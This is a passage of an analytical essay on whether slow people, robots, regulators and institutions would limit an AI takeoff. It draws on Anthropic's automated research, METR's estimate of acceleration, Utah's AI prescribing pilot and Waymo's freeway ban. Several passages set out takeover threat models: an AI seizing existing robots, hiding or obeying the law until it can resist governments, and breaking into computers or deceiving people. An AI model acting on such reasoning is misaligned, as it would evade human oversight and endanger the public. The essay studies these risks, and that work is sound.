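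Results for its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, show how uneven such skills can be. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an Apollo robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. It picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 45.7 per cent. An AI planning to rely on such robots would need to know which of these tasks its experiment resembled.

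Robots don't have to look like people to do lab work. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. When a recipe fails, software chooses a new one. In 2023 the lab's researchers announced that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was a new material. The robots had shortened the wait for physical work, but the researchers still needed to interpret the results correctly.

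Early in 2026 OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the machines tested them, and the model used the results to design the next set. The search covered more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds and cut the cost of making the protein by about 40 per cent. A fast mind gains most on problems like this, where it can test thousands of possibilities at once. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures.

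### Who builds the first machines

People mined the metal for these robots, made the chips and motors, built the factories and connected the power. An AI that wanted millions of robots would have to start with the workers and robots that already existed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a humanoid robot takes 1,000 hours of human labour to make, counting everything from mining to final assembly, and that it works 100 hours a week at half a person's pace. It would do 50 hours' worth of human labour a week, so it would need 20 weeks to do the work of making another robot. If robots could do every part of the job, and if materials and factory space kept up, their number could double every 20 weeks. Ten thousand robots would become about ten million in 200 weeks, or a little under four years. Robots that worked as fast as people would halve that time.

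If the robots could do only 90 per cent of the work of building more robots, people would have to put 100 hours into each one. Ten million robots would need a billion hours of human labour, roughly what 550,000 people do in a year. A large country could find that many workers, but it would have to train them and build workplaces for them. The first molecular factory would also depend on human labour, though on a smaller scale, because its parts would come from laboratories that people had built and still ran.

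People may do much of this work before a superintelligence exists. Car makers want robots for their own reasons, and drug companies already pay for automated laboratories. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence in the thirteenth century might need a long time to make advanced tools, but much less time in a world that already had protein synthesis and cameras fast enough to record a trillionth of a second. By that reasoning, a superintelligence that arrives later will have a shorter wait. If ten million capable robots already existed, it could start work as soon as it had hired or taken control of them.

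## Waiting for people to direct and check AI research

An AI that improves its own software can run most of its experiments without a technician or a robot. But it may have to wait while staff at the company where it works decide what it should try and whether to believe the results.

### One cycle of AI research

Suppose a team at an AI company notices that its model makes mistakes with very long documents. Somebody has to decide that this problem deserves more attention than the others on the team's list. Somebody then writes code to test a fix, perhaps a different mix of training data, and the company's chips train a small model on the new mix. If that model makes fewer mistakes, somebody has to judge whether the fix works or the test happened to be easy. Finally, somebody decides whether to use the fix in the next large model, which will take weeks to train on many of the company's chips.

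AI now does much of the work in the middle of this cycle, while people do most of it at the two ends. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers give Claude, its AI model, a goal and let it work out how to reach it. Claude also carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people do. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude's average speed-up was about threefold, and by April 2026 it was about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure is partly due to how slow the original code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster.

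Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

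Claude can do nearly the whole research cycle when it has a clear enough score to aim for. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so someone still had to find out how far to trust the result.

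### Ten times more work than anyone can read

When AI speeds up the middle of the research cycle, more work arrives at the end for people to check. Imagine a laboratory whose engineers write 200 code changes a day, which is as many as its reviewers can read. AI agents then raise the number to 2,000. One change in a hundred has a serious fault, and reviewers always notice it when they read the change.

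If the laboratory makes every change wait its turn, it still releases 200 a day, and the queue grows by 1,800 a day. After 20 working days, 36,000 changes are waiting, and a new one would wait 180 working days, or more than eight months. The laboratory might still gain something by picking the best 200 changes each day, if it can recognise them without reading them all.

Alternatively, the reviewers can read a random tenth of the changes and release the rest unread. They will find about 2 of the day's 20 faults and miss the other 18, but they will also learn roughly how common faults are. A week's sample of 1,000 changes should contain about 10 faults. If the reviewers found 30, the laboratory would know something had gone wrong and could stop releasing changes.

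Or the laboratory can have an AI read all 2,000 changes and pass the 200 most suspicious to people. The result then depends on how well the AI spots faults.

| Response | Changes released per day | Serious faults released per day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything waits for a person | 200 | 0 |
| People read a random tenth | about 2,000 | 18 |
| AI picks what people read and spots a third of the faults | about 2,000 | 13 |
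| AI picks what people read and spots nine in ten | about 2,000 | 2 |

Delegating the review gets rid of the queue, but people then have to check how well the AI reviewer works, which gets harder as it improves. Suppose people spend a quarter of their time on changes that the best reviewer in the table has passed, reading 50 a day. They would find a missed fault only about once every 18 working days, and it could take them most of a year to tell this reviewer from one that misses half as many faults.

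Anthropic also reports that human code review became "a new bottleneck" as its staff produced more code, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be added to the codebase. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The people who wrote and checked the code had missed these bugs, so the tool would have added to human review, but the test does not show how well it would work alone.

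### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic reported in its share prospectus that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The May figure was over 80 per cent, but it counted only lines that entered the company's main codebase and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders already estimated 90 per cent or more at that time, including scripts and experimental code. The rise from 80 to 90 may therefore partly reflect a difference in counting.

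Code is also only one part of research. A broader estimate, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which it sorts into levels of automation. At Level 4, Claude leads and people supervise. None of the work had yet reached Level 5, which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes to mean that AI handles a task with full autonomy.

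The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much of people's time supervision at Level 4 takes. A project slows down a great deal if a supervisor has to approve every experiment, but hardly at all if the supervisor only glances at it once a week. Anthropic could count the project as led by Claude in either case.

The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this agrees with other forecasting methods. But the trend covers only a few months, and a company will usually hand over the easiest work first. If the remaining work is harder to hand over, the trend will flatten before it reaches 100 per cent.

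### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

These shares measure who does the work, and a company could hand over most of its work to AI without progressing any faster. METR tried to measure the progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

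METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

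The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR did not determine which explanation is right.

METR also asked how much of the acceleration came from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Globaia reports that METR found the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and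 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers did describe "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis is the part of the assessment most relevant to whether slow people are holding the company back.

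### Why progress did not speed up more

A doubling is a large change for one year, but it is small given that Claude writes 90 per cent of the code. If writing code had taken 90 per cent of researchers' time and AI had cut that to nothing, Amdahl's law would give a tenfold speed-up. So researchers must spend much of their time on something other than writing code.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a good part of it is experiments. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra works backwards from the doubling. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Anthropic's training compute has not started growing faster, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If compute normally supplies a third of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double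 the total, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2. If it supplies half, they must improve three times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the formula where a hundred times the labour gave only ten times the pace. Researchers would then have to get four to nine times as much done to improve algorithms two to three times as fast with no extra experiments. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. That would be like everyone at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside.

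Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's guess, but they are not very reliable judges of this. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was about four times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR has also found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

If Cotra is roughly right, people's work at Anthropic has sped up far more than the company's progress has, and waiting for chips now slows the company more than waiting for people does. That would count against More's picture of a fast mind surrounded by slow colleagues, because the colleagues have become faster too. But the tenfold figure comes from an assumed formula and METR did not measure it. A laboratory that lost most of its time to meetings and code review could also show a twofold gain. Cotra adds that if the acceleration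 compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### The work between tasks

Narayanan thinks people will remain a bottleneck even if AI learns to do every task that anyone can describe. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's automation chart, Narayanan argued that people were moving from one claim to a stronger one without noticing. AI may still need help with a task that people delegate to it. Automating many tasks does not automate the process they belong to, and automating the process does not necessarily speed up progress. Faster progress is also not the same as recursive self-improvement, which might not lead to an intelligence explosion.

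The step from tasks to processes matters most here. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to an AI. They keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to write down but necessary for the whole process. In the long-document example, someone might notice, without having been assigned to check, that another team's results contradict the new finding or that customers rarely use documents that long.

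Narayanan cites ordinary software as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need their engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Some people had expected an explosion of new software and thought programmers would become obsolete. He also suspects that researchers who use similar models will have increasingly similar ideas, so the field will discover less even though each researcher produces more.

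The precedent is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's code share as a measure of speed. METR's assessment, published two months later, is evidence against the stronger suggestion that greater productivity might not speed up AI progress at all. Narayanan could reply that METR measured progress by test scores, and that researchers learn only in hindsight which advances mattered.

His argument also does not establish how narrow the bottleneck is, and a takeoff could still be very fast if the work between tasks took only a small share of the original time. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he allowed that recursive self-improvement might break with past trends.

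### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Lambert argues in his Interconnects essay that for self-improvement to run away, models must be able to keep building new models, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency over time. He expects AI to become central to AI research without meeting these conditions. As companies add agents and computing power, more of the effort will be lost to friction and repetition. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" and thinks that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

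One of the losses arises because only a narrow part of research can be automated. Agents can already work on a model's training code for hours, keeping each change that lowers its error on a test. But a lower error does not always make the model more useful. A leading model also has to be good at many things, and a change that helps with mathematics may make it a worse writer. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by getting many ideas to work together. He says that in the later stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

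Salvaggio describes a test that supports Lambert on this point. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for AI research. AI agents investigated the questions without seeing the papers, and the human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research. They did not take in feedback, and they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

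These agents had no answer key, unlike Claude when it sped up training code. The agents in Anthropic's safety project had a score to raise, and METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. So the evidence for very fast AI research comes mostly from problems where a computer can check the answer, while the evidence for a lasting human role comes mostly from those where a person has to judge it.

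In March 2026, Lambert predicted at least a year of rapid progress, so METR's doubling does not prove him wrong. A rate of progress that kept rising through 2027 would be much harder to reconcile with his forecast.

### "Human time will drop out"

Some people inside the AI companies expect AI to learn this judgement too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

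One research scientist at a leading company said a model had to reach certain thresholds before it could improve by itself, and asked in particular whether it could evaluate its own answers. Once it could, the scientist said, human time, a massive constraint on progress, "will drop out". Others worried more about different limits. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants mentioned possible constraints on automating AI research, including computing power in 11 and data in 5.

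Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. That skill is very close to the scientist's threshold. Lambert and the scientist could therefore agree on what AI still lacked in 2025 and disagree only about whether AI would acquire it soon.

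The study is useful for its reasoning but cannot show how common a view is. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, the sample was not random, and no second person checked how Field sorted the answers into themes. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but they also chose to work there, and their employers have a reason to impress investors.

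Anthropic makes a different argument, that AI could speed up research enormously even if it never learns to choose good questions. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If people only set the direction, each could steer far more work than before.

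That sounds right for the next few years, but it would still leave a cap, though a higher one. Anthropic's staff already have more ideas and half-built tools than they can follow up. People may also be needed in this role only until AI's judgement catches up with theirs, as happened with the human partners of chess programs.

### Why companies remove human steps

A human review slows a company down more, relative to its competitors, as the rest of its work gets faster. Suppose two companies each need eight weeks of AI work to produce a new generation of their model, and one of them adds a two-week human review. That company takes ten weeks per generation, so it completes 5.2 generations a year while its competitor completes 6.5. If AI then cuts the eight weeks to one, the company with the review takes three weeks per generation and completes about 17 a year, while its competitor completes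 52. The two-week review now reduces the company's output by two thirds, up from a fifth.

One of Field and colleagues' participants, a Chinese professor, expected this to happen once AI could run complete research cycles. The professor said people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". That probably overstates it, because a review that stops a faulty training run saves more time than it takes, so a company has good reason to keep it. Competition mainly threatens checks that protect people outside the company, or that guard against harm too unlikely or too distant to affect next year's sales.

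Narayanan wants to keep some of these checks even if AI could do without them. He thinks the human bottleneck is good, and essential for keeping people in control. People need not approve every task, as long as they step in at enough points to understand the process and change its course. He worries about a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people stepping in. He thinks that loop would be easier for governments to regulate than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses.

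Some company leaders also say they want to go more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry on 12 September to slow the improvement of its models. METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic says that stopping on its own would do little except change which company leads. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

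Verification is the difficult part. Anthropic notes that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly carried on could take the lead. Checking that people still review the work may be even harder than counting chips, because a reviewer who approves every change unread leaves similar records to one who reads them all carefully. METR had unusually good access, at one company's invitation, and still could not publish most of its best evidence. Competitors would need inspections they trust, at least as thorough as METR's, at every leading company.

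They would also have to agree on when a limit applies. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it defines as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but called a higher figure plausible in a private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

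So people could choose to keep AI research at human speed even after AI no longer needed their help, but only as long as everyone who could do the research without human help kept to the agreement. In the example of the two companies, a company that dropped its two-week review would triple its pace, and its competitors might not find out until its next model appeared.

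## Whether slow companies, regulators and customers would hold back a takeoff

An AI company can drop its own review steps but not those of other organisations. A hospital decides when to trust a new system, and a state agency decides whether a car may operate without a driver. More was thinking of organisations like these when he predicted that a superintelligence would work mostly at the pace of others.

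### Why organisations might stay slow

According to More, the idea of a world transformed overnight "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". A programmer can change a program in a minute, but a company that wants to change has to agree on a plan, retrain people and renegotiate with its suppliers. He called this the "stickiness of economic forces and institutions" and expected it to slow the effects of a superintelligence even if the superintelligence appeared suddenly.

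He also expected the rest of the world to improve, with billions of people with enhanced abilities working in corporations linked by better software. He thought that even a very advanced superintelligence would make no dramatic difference in such a world. This is a reason to doubt that one AI would dominate everybody else, but an odd reason to expect slow change, because a world of smarter people in better-run companies would itself change quickly.

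Bostrom similarly wrote in *Superintelligence* that "organizations operated by humans are confined to work on human timescales". He was considering whether people could reach superintelligence without AI, by organising themselves better, and he concluded that this route could produce only a slow takeoff. The remark applies less to organisations that use AI. People run stock exchanges, but computers match the orders in a tiny fraction of a second. An organisation's speed depends on which decisions its people keep for themselves, and they may hand more decisions to AI as it improves.

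### The argument in 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put forward a modern version of More's view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's abilities will. They disagree with people who think a superintelligence would overcome all such obstacles, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

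Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. An AI that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. If it also chose better candidates, so that half of them passed their trials instead of a tenth, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, but each one would still take six years. Shortening those six years would require changing the trials. They want researchers to ask how to do that, for instance by finding out what prevents drug developers from doing more of the testing on computers.

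*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that where mistakes are dangerous, concern for safety can make the use of AI lag decades behind its invention. A hospital might adopt a system sooner if it were plainly better than its doctors, but someone would first have to show that it was better, which usually means trying it on patients.

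### An acne app in Utah

Utah has begun to let an AI write first-time prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. It offers only treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a sample weekly.

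So the doctors' share of the work shrinks quickly. The first two stages also end after a set number of patients rather than a set number of months, so a popular app could get through them in weeks. The scope of the permission is much harder to change. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to provide only the services in its approved proposal, for 12 months, and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. All the parties must sign any amendment. The AI, which prescribes acne cream, could not start treating heart disease until they had signed, even if it became capable of doing so.

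Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. The case shows that a regulator can let AI into a profession in stages and remove most human checks early, but it is poor evidence of how long this would take for cancer drugs, which are much riskier than an acne cream.

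### Waymo and the California freeways

Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site. The order applied only to California, but the company stopped its freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

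This was Waymo's second halt of the year. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, after several cars drove into closed sections, and was returning by 29 July. After that pause of two or three months, the cars made the same kind of mistake again.

That makes the ban weaker evidence for More's view than it first appears. The cars had a fault that a more capable AI might not have had. Still, the company would have to prove that a better driver was safer, which could take a while. Suppose a car makes a certain dangerous mistake once in a million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a new version makes it less often than that, the company needs about three million miles without the mistake. A fleet of 300 cars, each driving 500 miles a day, would take 20 days, and 30 cars would take 200. Greater intelligence doesn't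 reduce the number of miles needed, although a regulator might agree to count simulated ones.

### What the productivity figures can rule out

If AI were already transforming most workplaces, Americans should be producing much more per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated growth in output per hour at 2.1 per cent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4 per cent on 8 December, which is close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

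Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, so about half of the year's increase came in those three months. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and several more like this one would be needed before anyone could treat it as the start of a new trend.

The yearly figure rules out a large effect across the economy. If AI had made every worker 10 per cent more productive within the year, the increase would be obvious. But a small industry can change a great deal without moving the national average much. Anthropic's sales equal roughly a fifth of one per cent of American output, so the company could have doubled the pace of its research, as METR thinks it has, without any visible effect on national productivity.

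### What more than a billion users can show

People have taken up chatbots much faster than one might guess from the productivity figures. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people worldwide. That is about a twelvefold increase in less than three years, though the comparison is inexact because the later figure covers all of OpenAI's products.

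ChatGPT avoided most of the delays that More described. People already had phones and internet connections, they could start without asking an employer, and no agency had to license each new use. Its growth shows that customers are not always slow, but the number of weekly users doesn't measure how much they rely on it, since someone who asks for one recipe a week is counted. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024 and found that nearly 40 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

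OpenAI can replace the model behind its app for all of its many users within days. A law firm might take three years to adopt its first AI system, train its staff and connect its files, and then receive a far more capable system overnight. Future delays in adopting AI may therefore be shorter than past ones, unless firms or regulators insist on fully testing every new version.

### Whether a takeoff needs customers

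Even if every hospital, school and government office took 20 years to adopt AI, a few companies could use it to build better AI in the meantime. So slow adoption elsewhere is not, by itself, a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that slow companies, regulators and customers would hold back a takeoff. They take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, and their doubts are about what AI can do. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

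*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slow institutions preclude a fast takeoff. It argues that a superintelligence would need power supplies, factories, trained employees, and teams of lawyers to obtain permits and write contracts, and that neither money nor intelligence could brush aside the legal system "in an afternoon". But most of these are things an AI would need to overpower governments, and it could become superintelligent before it needed them.

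The post's better argument is that an AI could not openly defy the law until it was strong enough to resist governments, and it would have to gain that strength while still subject to the law. A commenter replied that self-copying molecular machines could make it that strong within days, with "no lawyers required". Nobody has built such machines, and without them an AI that wanted power over the physical world would have to obey the law for some time, or hide.

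Slow institutions could still delay the takeoff itself if they supplied something AI companies could not do without. That might be customers' money, though large cash reserves could replace it for a while.

Slow institutions can also limit the data an AI learns from. Waymo's cars need experience of construction zones to learn how to behave in them, so a freeway ban can slow their learning as well as the company's business. Waymo plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car, but that will probably provide much less experience than a full taxi service would. Similarly, to surpass the best nurses or judges, an AI may need records of their work that hospitals and courts are slow to share.

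AI research depends much less on outsiders for material to learn from. An AI company can learn from its own code, failed experiments and researchers, and it can run a new experiment without asking a customer. AI might therefore become far better than people at AI research while still mediocre at nursing, in which case it would not yet be a full superintelligence. It might then learn nursing from much less data than today's systems need, but nobody knows how much less.

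Permits matter most for equipment, so a slow planning office can delay a new data centre but not a takeoff on chips that are already running. Rules about selling AI also have limited effect, because a company barred from releasing a model can usually still use it for its own research. A government would have to regulate how companies use AI internally to slow that research directly.

### New firms in place of slow ones

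More described the slow organisations around a superintelligence as "dominant", but they may not stay that way. If somebody can start a new accounting firm in which AI does nearly all the work, an AI does not have to persuade an old firm to reorganise. The new firm has no staff to retrain, and if it charges a tenth of the usual price, the old firm has to change or lose its customers. Nolla, a company of this kind, built its own AI service and took it directly to the regulator.

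Even then, customers can't all move at once. If the old firms' clients have one-year contracts that end evenly through the year, only half of them can switch in the first six months, however good the offer is. Some will wait longer to see how the new firm handles a tax audit. This kind of competition could transform an office industry in two or three years. That would be very fast by normal standards, but still far too slow to matter in a takeoff of a few weeks.

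New firms also have to obey the same laws as old ones. Nolla had no medical bureaucracy to overcome, but it still needed Utah's permission. Waymo lost access to freeways even though it didn't have to win over any taxi companies.

Another obstacle is that established companies and governments own most of the mines, hospitals, ports and power lines. A new firm can build its own, which takes years, or buy them from owners who may refuse to sell. Buying a whole company is quicker, but American law makes most large mergers wait 30 days after the companies notify regulators, and an investigation can take much longer. An AI also cannot simply run a company in its own name. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. This rule might cause little delay, since a director can sign whatever the AI proposes, but it gives a person the chance to refuse.

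These limits apply to an AI, or an owner, that needs other people's consent. They do much less to stop one that breaks into computers or deceives people, and slow organisations are easier targets. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a useful AI system may also take years to replace software that an AI can break into. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence against its risks. If they are right about how slowly institutions change, institutions will also be slow to build resilience.

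## Whether past bottlenecks were removed or lasted

Slow organisations have delayed many useful technologies, but some limits that once looked permanent have disappeared. Yudkowsky and Hanson both argue from such precedents, Yudkowsky mostly from the history of life and Hanson from the history of economic growth. They disagree about how large a break from the past to expect when something new takes over the slowest part of a process.

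### Brains after genes

For most of the history of life, natural selection was the only source of complicated new designs. It is slow because useful mutations arise by chance, and their carriers then have to outbreed the rest of the population. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky says that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

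Brains let people try out designs in their heads, as in Vinge's analogy, and tell one another what worked, so designs can improve without faster mutation. Yudkowsky infers that a new process that skips an old one's slow step need not have the same speed limit.

He illustrated the point in *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence and are discussing what early humans might do. The sceptic argues that brains cannot build anything complicated because they have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The believer answers that brains will find some other way of making things, but cannot say what. The sceptic accuses the believer of treating brains as "magic fairy dust". The believer turned out to be right, because people had hands and learned to make tools.

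More's claim that a superintelligence would need money and cooperation resembles the sceptic's claim about ribosomes. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy proves nothing, and said he mainly meant it to show how absurd intelligence would have seemed before it existed. One commenter called it a brilliant parable about what is possible, but said it has no bearing on what is probable.

Yudkowsky expects an even bigger break with AI because, he argues, every earlier process had a part it could not improve. Natural selection produces better animals, but the animals hardly ever improve natural selection. People invented writing and science, but they still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. He calls this part the "protected level" and argues that a self-improving AI would not have one, since it could rewrite the program that does the rewriting.

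The history of brains also gives some support to the view that bottlenecks last. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 10,000 years ago. They could invent things without waiting for natural selection, yet for most of that time their technology changed very slowly, perhaps because small, scattered groups without writing could not accumulate much knowledge. People have also not replaced all of the older biological processes, since ribosomes still build every human body and pregnancy still takes nine months.

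Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump in capability had a cause that AI does not share. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Language and culture let people pass on a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate. This weakens the analogy with brains, but it doesn't address the separate argument about an AI that rewrites itself.

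### Three changes in the growth rate

Hanson tried to turn Yudkowsky's account into a prediction. If changes to the process of invention matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. But the three increases were of similar size. Hanson also doubted that writing had led to farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers.

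Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. A new breed of wolf might hunt 20 per cent better but need 10 per cent more food, so the same supply of prey would support fewer wolves. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his theory to the historical record, he would need other data to justify much confidence in it. Yudkowsky later proposed that each side write down how much improvement it expects from each investment in intelligence and say which assumptions history has ruled out.

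Hanson gives his estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. For the hunting era, he uses population as a stand-in for the size of the economy.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

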